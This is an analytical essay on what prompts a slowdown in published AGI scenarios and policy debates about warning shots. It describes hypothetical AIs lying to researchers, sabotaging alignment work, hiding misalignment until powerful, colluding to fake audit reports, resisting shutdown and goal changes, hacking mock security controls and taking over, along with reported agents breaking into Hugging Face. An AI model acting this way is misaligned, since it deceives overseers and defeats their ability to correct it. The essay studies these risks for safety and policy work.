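# What prompts a slowdown in published AGI scenarios other than AI 2027

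## What a slowdown trigger is and how the scenarios are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, across many fields, at least as well as they can. Since 2021, researchers, former AI company employees and policy institutes have published scenarios that describe how AGI might arrive as a sequence of events. In some scenarios, people slow AI development because researchers find something alarming. In others, they slow it only after a disaster, or never. A slowdown trigger is the event or finding in a scenario that leads people with power over AI development to slow, stop or redirect it.

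### The basic terms

Writers define AGI differently, so two who both predict it for 2030 may mean quite different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND staff checked and revised, sets the threshold at systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), require a machine to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition can move the date by decades. In the expert survey that the RAND report cites, the median estimate is 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

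Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI. The usual definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes from Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems do that research faster still. Genewein and colleagues explain that the growth rate, which stays constant under ordinary exponential growth, could then rise as capability rises. They add that frictions normally flatten such curves, and that nobody yet knows where the frictions begin for automated AI research. The faster capability grows, the less time people have to respond between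 the first warning sign and the harm.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Developers try to reward honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable tasks they cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so they reward both. A system trained this way may pass its tests while pursuing other goals, and the first signs of a problem are likely to be ambiguous.

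### What counts as a scenario

Unlike a forecast that only gives a date or a probability, a scenario tells a story, so its author has to decide which people are involved. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, from the present day to an ending, then discarded the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people.

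Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely to come true as written. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggests that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, not as the team's median expectation. It can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the contingencies that defence planners study, which planners prepare for because they are plausible and consequential, without first settling how probable they are.

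The comparison covers published accounts that describe a sequence of events leading toward AGI or beyond it. It excludes survey medians, lists of risks and general arguments for a pause, however influential, because they don't describe such a sequence. *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, qualifies because its events lead toward AGI. He had meant to continue it to AGI but ended it at 2026, as he recalls in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

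Authors write scenarios to forecast, to warn, to argue about national security, to help governments plan or to recommend a policy, and their purpose shapes the trigger. An author who wants to warn has a reason to let warning signs go unheeded, while one recommending a policy has a reason to let them prompt a slowdown. The purpose can also change within a single work. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending they found most plausible, in which the leading company races on. They then wrote a second ending from the same moment by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, but they do not offer it as a recommendation.

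### A branch point for comparison

In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to slow down comes in the autumn of 2027, and the other scenarios can usefully be compared with it. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. In the scenario's summary, researchers discover that Agent-4 has lied to them about results in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model), probably because the finished work could expose its misalignment. The full text has weaker evidence at this stage. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when testers add random noise to it, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage, and probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover where its work gives no reason for them. Alignment researchers circulate a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October. After a public outcry,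 the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who must choose between withdrawing Agent-4 and carrying on, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In one ending they vote 6–4 to carry on, and the AI's successors kill humanity in 2030. In the other they vote 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control, though a very small group holds most of the power.

### Evidence, crisis or neither

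A scenario is *evidence-driven* when research findings, tests or leaked documents prompt the change of course before serious harm occurs. For example, the committee votes before anyone has died, on the basis of a memo whose meaning its members dispute. A scenario is *crisis-driven* when the prompt is visible harm, a near miss or a sudden strategic shock, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or a rival's unexpected leap ahead. It has an *absent trigger* when nothing prompts a slowdown, either because no warning appears or because people see the warnings and carry on. These labels were made for this comparison and do not appear in the scenarios, and another reader could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

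Some cases are mixed, and their label depends on what the people with power are responding to when they decide. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is mainly evidence-driven, but the committee responds to immense public pressure as well as its own fear of misalignment. In the race ending, the committee has the same memo, but the trigger is absent. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case the trigger would be absent for a different reason.

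A *warning shot* is an incident that shows a danger clearly while there is still time to respond. It becomes a slowdown trigger only if people respond by slowing, stopping or redirecting development. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI. The theft alarms the White House, which responds with tighter security and cyberattacks on the Chinese project. But it isn't a slowdown trigger, because OpenBrain keeps building stronger models.

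### Five questions for every scenario

Labels lose most of the detail, so the comparison puts five questions to each scenario:

1. What signal appears?
2. Who sees it?
3. How do they read it?
4. What do they decide?
5. What effect does the decision have?

In *AI 2027*, the warning passes through several steps before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, detects the anomalies. The alignment researchers can write a memo but cannot switch Agent-4 off. The company's leaders can, but they fear losing the lead to China. Congress and the public learn of the problem only because someone breaks the rules and leaks it. Each step takes time, and some understanding of the evidence is probably lost along the way.

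The people who see the signal also disagree about what it means. The worried researchers think the anomalies form a pattern. Their colleagues reply that the probes and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour often raise false alarms, and that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm under constant monitoring anyway. The evidence at that point fits both readings. The executives and defence officials who make the decision are not neutral, because according to the AI 2027 summary they stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

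The decision and its effect need separate questions because a scenario can contain a signal, a debate and a response and still have no slowdown. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain responds to the memo by modifying the model's written principles and retraining it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment.

In the slowdown ending, the company first cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies about their earlier work. The leadership has enough evidence to shut the system down only after this questioning. The committee had to act on suspicion to get that proof, and would have voted to race if it had insisted on proof first.

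### The timing condition

A correct decision can still come too late. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer reverse the loss of control, even if they notice it. A trigger can matter only if

**time from signal to point of no return > time to decide + time to take effect**

The time to decide runs from when the signal appears until the decision, so it includes any weeks when nobody has noticed the signal or a memo about it sits unread. The time to take effect runs from the decision until the measure restrains the dangerous work. This may include waiting for inspectors to reach the data centres or for a rival to sign an agreement.

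In an invented example, testers find in month 3 that a new model conceals some of its abilities. If nothing changes, people will lose control in month 15, twelve months later. The government takes four months to decide to license large training runs, and the licensing office needs another ten to hire staff, write rules and start refusing applications. The measure takes hold in month 17, two months too late, although the warning came a year ahead and the measure would have worked if it had been in place in time.

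Suppose instead that officials had agreed beforehand which test result would require licences, and so needed only one month to decide. The licences would take effect in month 14, with a month to spare. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers prepare by setting explicit triggers for reassessment, tied to observable developments such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger would make planners revise their assumptions. It would not halt anything by itself, but it could shorten a later decision by weeks or months. Officials in *AI 2027* make a similar preparation in August, a month before the anomalies surface, when they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

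In the race ending of AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The anomalies surface in September and the committee votes in October, so a measure has roughly two months to work. By then Agent-4 makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as used to take a year, so a month of meetings allows about four years' worth. The two months leave time to cut the links between copies of Agent-4, but probably not to negotiate a treaty with China, which the less worried side in the debate dismisses as extreme and unlikely.

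The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the race ending, OpenBrain's patches are quick but do not work. The condition also uses the point of no return on the current path, but a measure that partly works after five months might delay that point and leave time for the rest.

In every scenario, the characters don't know when the point of no return will come, but the author chooses that date, as well as when the signal appears and how fast the committee acts. A story in which the warning arrives in time is therefore no evidence that real warnings will. Such a story is useful for the assumptions its author had to make to get that result, which readers can check one at a time.

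### Slowing down and other changes of course

A change of course is any deliberate departure from the existing path, such as a pause, a slower pace, a treaty, a government takeover or sabotage of a rival. Only some of these slow AI development, and readers can easily mistake a dramatic intervention for a cautious one.

Nationalisation changes who is in charge, and whether the work then goes faster or slower depends on what the new managers want. Even in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This is done to protect OpenBrain's lead, and it raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's own research does slow down, but the more transparent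 model that replaces Agent-4 still speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4.

Someone who wants a central project to be able to stop must therefore design the stopping mechanisms separately. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or the leadership can start.

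Sabotage slows the rival, if it works, so that the saboteur need not slow down. (In *AI 2027* the American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage.)

Treaties vary most of all. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 to end their arms build-up and deploy AI peacefully. The misaligned AIs on both sides have arranged the agreement to suit themselves, and it leaves AI in charge of more and more of the economy. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave people free to use current, safe AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since proposed its own slowdown, AI 2040, which would delay superintelligence until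 2040.

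## Arguments about whether warnings arrive in time

The timing condition assumes that a warning appears and that people react to it. Researchers have argued about both assumptions since at least 2017, so an author whose scenario includes a timely warning is taking a side, even without saying so.

### Seven takeover stories compared

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. By takeover they meant any future where AI systems with goals that people would reject make the most consequential decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote three of the seven stories, including two in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

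The stories differ mainly in how suddenly AI capability jumps, whether one system or many take over, and what goals those systems have. Speed also largely determines how AI systems gain power. A system that leaps ahead almost overnight starts with little power and has to seize it, while systems that improve over years mostly receive it as companies and governments give them more and more to run.

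| Story | Pace | AI systems | How people lose control | Warnings along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | It seizes power soon after release | None that leave time to act |
| Flash economy | Sudden, over months | Several | They build well-defended industries of their own | Few, and the first year seems wonderful |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | People hand over one decision after another | Few visible disasters |
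| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | People hand over infrastructure, then the systems seize the rest | Many small accidents, which engineers patch |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Automated companies use up resources that people need to live | Obvious signs over several years |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | The systems break away during a crisis | Worsening failures, some perhaps violent |
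| Soft takeoff | Gradual | Many, then one | One project pulls ahead and defeats the rest | Left open |

In three of these stories, people see plenty of warnings and lose control anyway. The seven stories don't cover every danger. In a survey, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. They gave about half to the brain-in-a-box scenario and the two parts of Christiano's essay, and about a quarter to war and misuse.

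### How speed and quick fixes change the warnings

After the comparison, Martin wrote an analysis, with Clarke's help, of what each story has to assume. He begins with takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability rises once systems approach human level. In a fast story, nobody has to act foolishly after the system's release, because people have no time to respond. In a slow story, misaligned systems are at work for years and things may go wrong in public, so the author has to explain why people keep deploying them. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, the incentive to keep using a risky system because it makes money or wins wars. The more warnings a slow story contains, the stronger that pressure must be for the story to end badly.

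Slow progress leaves more time to respond, but it doesn't guarantee clear warnings. People give power to systems that seem to behave well. They would probably stop using a system that was obviously dangerous from the start, so the systems that end up in control are the ones whose misalignment shows late.

Martin's other factor is what he calls hackability, the extent to which short-term fixes can correct misbehaviour. Christiano's third story has a good example. An automated factory colludes with the AI auditors that value its output, and together they report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. Engineers first have to notice the fraud. Then they have to choose a fix, such as adding sensors or penalising collusion in training. What happens next depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be:

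- If fixes keep working however capable the systems become, engineers correct the faults as they go and the AI ends up safe. Nobody needs a slowdown.
- If fixes never work, factories go on cheating whatever the engineers try. Accidents pile up that nobody can repair, and Martin hopes that these would persuade people to slow down until somebody finds a lasting solution.
- If fixes work only up to a point, the new sensors catch the collusion and the reports look honest again. Managers gain confidence and automate more. When the systems become capable enough to fool the sensors too, they control a much larger part of the economy.

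The outcome is worst in the middle case, where engineers can fix the visible failures but not the deeper problem. Martin thought AI was heading there unless researchers found better techniques, because the most workable method he could see was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges. This makes it risky to count on a warning shot, since competent engineers would remove most of the evidence of the deeper problem. These concerns don't apply in a fast takeoff, which leaves no time for fixes.

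The hopeful case, in which unfixable AI causes a string of accidents, implicitly assumes that the systems misbehave before they are clever enough to hold back. If the factory AI and the auditor AI both plan far ahead, each can work out that somebody would probably catch the fraud, and both will wait. Clarke and Martin still thought early accidents plausible, because companies have a reason to deploy systems as soon as they are profitable, possibly well before the systems can plan that far ahead.

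A bigger warning shot is not always more useful, because accidents also do damage, and a society that has suffered several may respond worse to the next. In one of Martin's own scenarios, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. These disasters leave people too weak to resist a takeover by fairly modest AI systems.

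Martin offers two conflicting precedents for how strong competitive pressure would be once the danger was visible. The nuclear powers did not use their weapons in every war where doing so might have given them a temporary advantage, but countries kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. AI will resemble the climate case more closely if the profits come years before the harm, and if the harm falls on society at large rather than on the developer.

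### Christiano's two failure stories

Christiano wrote his essay to counter the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In its first part, people lose influence because machine learning is much better at goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system trained on the reports will use whichever method works. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they automate it too, with its own measurable target.

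In Christiano's scenario, most people grow richer. He expects a vague public feeling that something has gone wrong and some badly directed demands for reform, while informed people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. Countries that do slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a particular moment when most people recognise the failure, and so no event for anyone to respond to. If a government chose a threshold in advance, such as a share of official decisions that no human reviews, the systems in this scenario would learn to keep that number low because it is easily measured.

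The scenario in the second part of *What failure looks like* ends suddenly. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good performance gains it influence. Selecting for systems that seem honest then favours those best at seeming honest. Some systems fail early and visibly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off. But Christiano warns that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

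In Christiano's scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then knocks out a few automated systems, creating unfamiliar conditions in which other systems fail too. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano expects this to happen as soon as people could not recover from it, so the event that would convince everybody comes too late. A slowdown would have to be prompted by the small accidents before it.

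In a scenario Christiano described in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, recognizing the problem would not be enough to fix it. People have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers and have no other workforce to fall back on. The AI workers do almost everything that gets done, don't want the arrangement reversed, and are powerful enough to prevent it.

In comments under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its mild language hid the ending, in which AI controls the world's military force. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow soon after the gradual decline, perhaps within a year. He had chosen to describe the last period in which people could still act. A year is a short time for that, since even negotiators who had just lived through a pandemic needed more than three years to complete the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement.

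Shulman also doubted that a world only half under human control would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else. If he is right, the slow decline in Christiano's first part is unlikely, and much depends on whether the first corrections work. Christiano said in the same exchange that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

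### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) bases his argument on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Each person in a group tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and the others are doing the same.

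Yudkowsky argues that AGI will produce smoke but no fire alarm. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, but everybody hears an alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed, and a sceptic can say something similar about any later achievement. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot rely on experts either. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The AI researchers of 2017 said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, or when their machines impressed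 them in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that AGI would already exist by then.

The best reply is a reader's comment under the essay. People leave a building when the alarm rings partly because their schools drilled them to do it. If training explains much of why people leave, the signal needn't be especially clear. A government could pick a somewhat arbitrary signal, decide what it would do and rehearse the response. The commenter accepts that no alarm will sound by itself, but points out that somebody had to install the ones in buildings too. The proposal's weakness is that officials must agree on the plan while the signs are still in dispute, though that should be easier than agreeing, in the middle of an argument, that the time has come to act.

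Yudkowsky's argument also concerns evidence that AGI is near, but people can restrict a dangerous system without agreeing on how near it is. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers needs to be restrained whether AGI is two or forty years away.

Some of the embarrassment Yudkowsky described has since gone. In September 2026 ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, publicly called the year's AI incidents "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That month Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. The disagreement has faded much less. President Trump called the fears a hoax in the week of the House letter. Yudkowsky had said that talk of imminent AGI might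 become respectable shortly before AGI arrived, and he expected the disputes to continue even then. So the openness of 2026 doesn't refute him, but fear of looking foolish now explains less of the inaction.

### Four ways a warning can fail

These arguments describe four ways a warning can fail: it never appears, the AI hides it, people can't agree on what it means, or people understand it but competition keeps them from acting. Each failure depends on different assumptions, and the events of 2025 and 2026 support some of these assumptions more than others.

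### When no warning appears

A catastrophe would come without warning only if AI went from harmless to unstoppable in one jump, or if engineers fixed every failure except the last. Recent incidents count against the strong claim that there will be no warnings at all. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026. It also covers JadePuffer, a ransomware operation discovered on 1 July that may, according to the security firm Sysdig, be the first to run automatically from end to end. Later that month, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

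The Mexican case involved a human attacker, so it is evidence of misuse more than of misalignment. None of these incidents shows whether a system capable of defeating humanity would first fail at something smaller. The Mexican attack and JadePuffer also drew little attention. Most people in AI policy missed the JadePuffer report, so it did little to warn them. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, presents one remedy, a framework for tracking signs of lost control and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return.

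### When the AI hides it

An AI that hides its misalignment must know that people are watching, care enough about the distant future to wait, and never slip up. If many systems are misaligned, all of them must wait, since one impatient system could expose the problem. Christiano also argued, in his exchange with Shulman, that most plausible routes to tampering with sensors pass through half-finished stages where a weaker AI could spot hints of corruption. He expected this protection to fail eventually, though quite late.

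The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence on whether warnings arrive in time, because people observe only the misbehaviour that an AI failed to hide or didn't try to hide. The complaint in the House letter is that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Poor monitoring is enough to explain that delay, but even a system that made no effort to deceive anyone would have had about a week to act before OpenAI noticed.

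### When the warning is ambiguous

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives the most detailed test of which events would be clear enough. An event must be likely, sudden and surprising, come early enough, and make a strong impression. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready.

A pandemic caused with AI's help would shock everybody but might never be recognised as an AI disaster. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. Governments would also want more AI to help them fight the pandemic. Armed robots have come into use gradually in Ukraine, where the army presents them as a way to save soldiers' lives. Attacks on power or water supplies are clearer warnings in some ways, since investigators can often show that AI took part. But the public is used to cyberattacks,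 and the likely response is to buy AI for defence.

The essay concludes that an effective warning shot may well never come. It was written by people who want an immediate halt to more capable AI and hope to persuade others not to wait, which gives them a reason to judge possible warning shots strictly. Their points about blame and backlash are still convincing.

The ambiguity argument assumes that people must agree on the facts before they act, and history only partly supports this. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island released negligible radiation and caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed how the United States regulated nuclear power. It led to no treaty, whereas Chernobyl led to two within five months, because the fallout crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft them. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*,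 calls the idea that small disasters will bring easy support for AI safety a fantasy. Preparation matters a great deal, and there was little of it in 2025, when the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed among its open questions what a suitable emergency plan would be and how a warning shot could lead to useful change.

The Hugging Face break-in was clearer than most of the cases imagined in the scenarios. OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, so the dispute in Washington could be about how to respond.

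### When competition prevents action

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race between developers to argue that a warning shot alone will change little. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that winning the race is worth V, that a disaster would cost both developers D, and that each developer's AI has some chance q of causing one. A developer who goes first expects V − q(own) × D. One who lets the rival go first expects −q(rival) × D. Subtracting the second from the first gives

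**advantage of going first = V + (q(rival) − q(own)) × D**

If V is 10 and each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the advantage of going first is 10 whether the harm from a disaster, D, is 100 or 1,000. In that case, a warning shot that makes everyone more afraid of disaster does not change the incentive to race. But if a developer puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the advantage of going first from 20 to 110. The paper also concludes that developers who think they are less likely than their rival to cause a disaster speed up after a warning shot.

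The argument depends on someone building the system anyway. If both developers could reliably stop, each would get zero, which is far better than the −90 expected from going first when a disaster means a loss of 1,000 and the risk is 10%. The model is therefore a reason to expect fear alone to have little effect, but a warning could still work if it changed the payoffs. The paper gives liability rules as an example of such a change, if the warning is severe enough to make regulators adopt them.

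By 23 July 2026, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their AI causes (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), and the hearing closed without agreement on next steps.

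The events of 2026 give more evidence for this failure than for the other three, at least in Congress. Many members understood the warning within weeks, and by the end of September they had bills and hearings but no agreed response. Competition with China only partly explains this. Congress has been slow to regulate technology for years, and a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly, as Scripps News points out, even though it involves no arms race. The ten House members asked for action "as soon as practicable" just as the House was leaving, a day early, for a recess that runs through the midterm elections.

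## Year-by-year forecasts, beginning with What 2026 Looks Like

Some authors write forwards from the present without choosing an ending first, so they can describe a warning before they know what it will lead to.

### How Kokotajlo wrote his forecast

*What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote it one year at a time, taking the earlier years as given and asking himself what would really happen next. Several times he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He posted the history in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such histories for its strategy discussions.

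In terms of probability, the method works like this:

**P(whole story) = P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × … × P(2026 given 2022 to 2025)**

If each of the five years had an even chance of being right given the years before it, the whole story would have about a 3% chance of being right. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from it quickly. An early error also matters more than a late one, because a mistake about 2024 changes the conditions for everything he wrote about 2025 and 2026. His account of why governments fail to act depends on a forecast about propaganda that begins in 2024.

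### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

In *What 2026 Looks Like*, the AIs of 2024 misbehave but don't deceive people in any clever way, so there are no obvious warning shots. For example, a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, measures engagement by average conversation length, and gets a chatbot that stalls to make conversations longer. Engineers notice and stop the stalling by writing a more careful reward (the score that training pushes the system to raise).

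People do notice a different danger, the use of AI to shape opinion. Russia uses language models to produce propaganda cheaply, political campaigns use polling data to train models that shift opinion, and recommendation systems nudge users towards approved views. Americans in both parties worry, but some mainly fear censorship and others foreign interference. Russia easily sets the two groups against each other because America is already so polarised.

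In What 2026 Looks Like, researchers test AIs for treachery in 2025. They ask the models whether they are aligned and whether larger versions would kill people. They also build honeypots, which are test situations where an AI can seemingly gain something by betraying people. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button or lie about the dangers of a proposed AI design. Others explain that unaligned AI will soon kill everybody. The press covers these results eagerly, but hardly anyone is shocked, because researchers can also construct situations in which the AIs refuse to press the button or announce that Islam is true. Anybody can pick out results to support almost any conclusion.

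An example with invented numbers shows why such results are weak evidence of treachery. Suppose a treacherous AI would press the button in 90% of these tests, and a harmless but suggestible one in 80%. Someone who initially gave treachery a 10% chance should raise that estimate only to 11% after watching an AI press the button. If harmless AIs pressed it in just 5% of tests, the same result would raise the estimate to 67%. A test that harmless AIs would pass would help the researchers in the story more than a more frightening result.

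In What 2026 Looks Like, AI assistants are useful and widespread by 2026, and propaganda has become much more powerful. The internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay mostly in one territory and adopt its opinions. Many countries have rules against AI propaganda, but these are patchy and officials often enforce them badly. Kokotajlo describes the American and many other Western governments as stuck, because their politicians are products of the same environment.

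The AIs' statements about themselves also stop being useful as evidence. Users ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. When an answer offends people, the company adjusts the training until the chatbot gives a safer one. The answers therefore come to reflect what users and companies reward, and if anyone knows what the chatbots really want, they can't convince others.

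Nothing prompts a slowdown in this scenario. Alignment researchers see plenty of evidence for one and journalists report it, but it persuades hardly anyone, and the governments that could restrict AI are too divided to do so.

The lack of a slowdown in *What 2026 Looks Like* is less informative than it seems, because the story ends before anyone has to decide what to do about a system that could take over. In a later comment, Kokotajlo recalled that his median date when he wrote it was around 2029, and that his unfinished draft for 2027 included an AI takeover, which he had found difficult to write. He also suspected that many readers who thought such events were more than twenty years away had agreed with the published part without noticing how close it came to takeover. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes on slowing down about ten months after the point where the earlier story ends. Since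 the draft ended in takeover, any slowdown in it must have failed, but readers can't tell whether people in the story saw a clear warning in 2027 or tried to act on one.

### How the forecast looked in 2026

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through *What 2026 Looks Like* with Kokotajlo year by year. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves, and that those models would lead to agents. His prediction about contrived tests also came true. Collier recalled that safety researchers tempted AIs into treachery many times in 2025, and that people then argued about the confusing results.

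Kokotajlo told Collier that he had included the claim about Islam in the essay as a control. If a tester can talk an AI into declaring a religion true, the tester can probably talk it into anything, and the button means little. He had since tried this briefly on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. The need for coaxing is a problem for his argument, which requires the contrary results to be about as easy to get as the alarming ones. If an AI betrays its users after a light hint but endorses a religion only after long persuasion, the betrayal is stronger evidence. One informal chat isn't enough to tell whether the two are equally easy to get.

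The propaganda forecast was much less accurate. Scott Alexander noted in *Introducing AI 2027* that the expected rise in propaganda hadn't happened, and Kokotajlo agreed in 2026 that he had basically been wrong. He had imagined that American conservatives would build their own internet, but instead Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo thought that technology companies had also become less willing to favour the left openly, which removed a reason for the right to leave. Collier suggested that developers had found it hard to give a model a political slant, since even Chinese models resemble other models on many questions of values.

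He did not give up the forecast entirely. He told Collier that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anybody realising it, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results and a company that wanted to influence votes would bias its chatbot only very slightly. That is possible, but an effect that nobody can detect doesn't support the forecast. The essay's account of government also depends on a visible change, the population splitting into separate information worlds, and by 2026 this had not happened to anything like the extent he described.

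The failed forecast weakens the essay's explanation of paralysis, in which AI propaganda divides the public and then its politicians, leaving governments unable to act. Kokotajlo can still blame polarisation that had little to do with AI, and he left room for this in 2021 by calling the effects extensions of trends that were years or decades old. But if ordinary politics is the obstacle, a clear enough warning could still get through, whereas if AI itself weakens the ability to respond, each year of delay makes a response less likely, however clear the warning. The letter in which ten House members from both parties called the incidents of 2026 warning shots fits the ordinary-politics explanation better, because those members evidently share the same information environment. Congress still had no agreed response by the end of that September. Kokotajlo was mostly right that governments would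 fail to act, but probably not for the reason he gave, and he deserves only modest credit because most people would have predicted five years of inaction.

His explanation of why test results fail to shock people has held up better, but it applies only to behaviour that researchers set out to produce. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was a real company outside the test, so nobody could dismiss the break-in as something a tester had coaxed out of them.

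### Familiar warnings in A History of the Future

*A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) is also chronological and places real companies and politicians in invented events. In this scenario, AI becomes enormously powerful without any single disaster, and the warnings reach more important people than they do in Kokotajlo's essay.

The earliest warnings come from alignment research. Between 2025 and 2027, researchers repeatedly catch models scheming, or pursuing hidden aims against their developers' wishes, but always in fairly artificial tests or in situations where it is unclear what the model should have done. They also find early evidence that models resist having their goals changed. Anthropic, the developer most worried about safety in the story, treats this as a research problem, and by 2027 it knows how to train a model that will accept such changes. In one of its experiments,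 a model is so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through mock security controls to stop other software from making the book happier. Researchers alter the model's internals and get one that is just as determined to write a happy novel.

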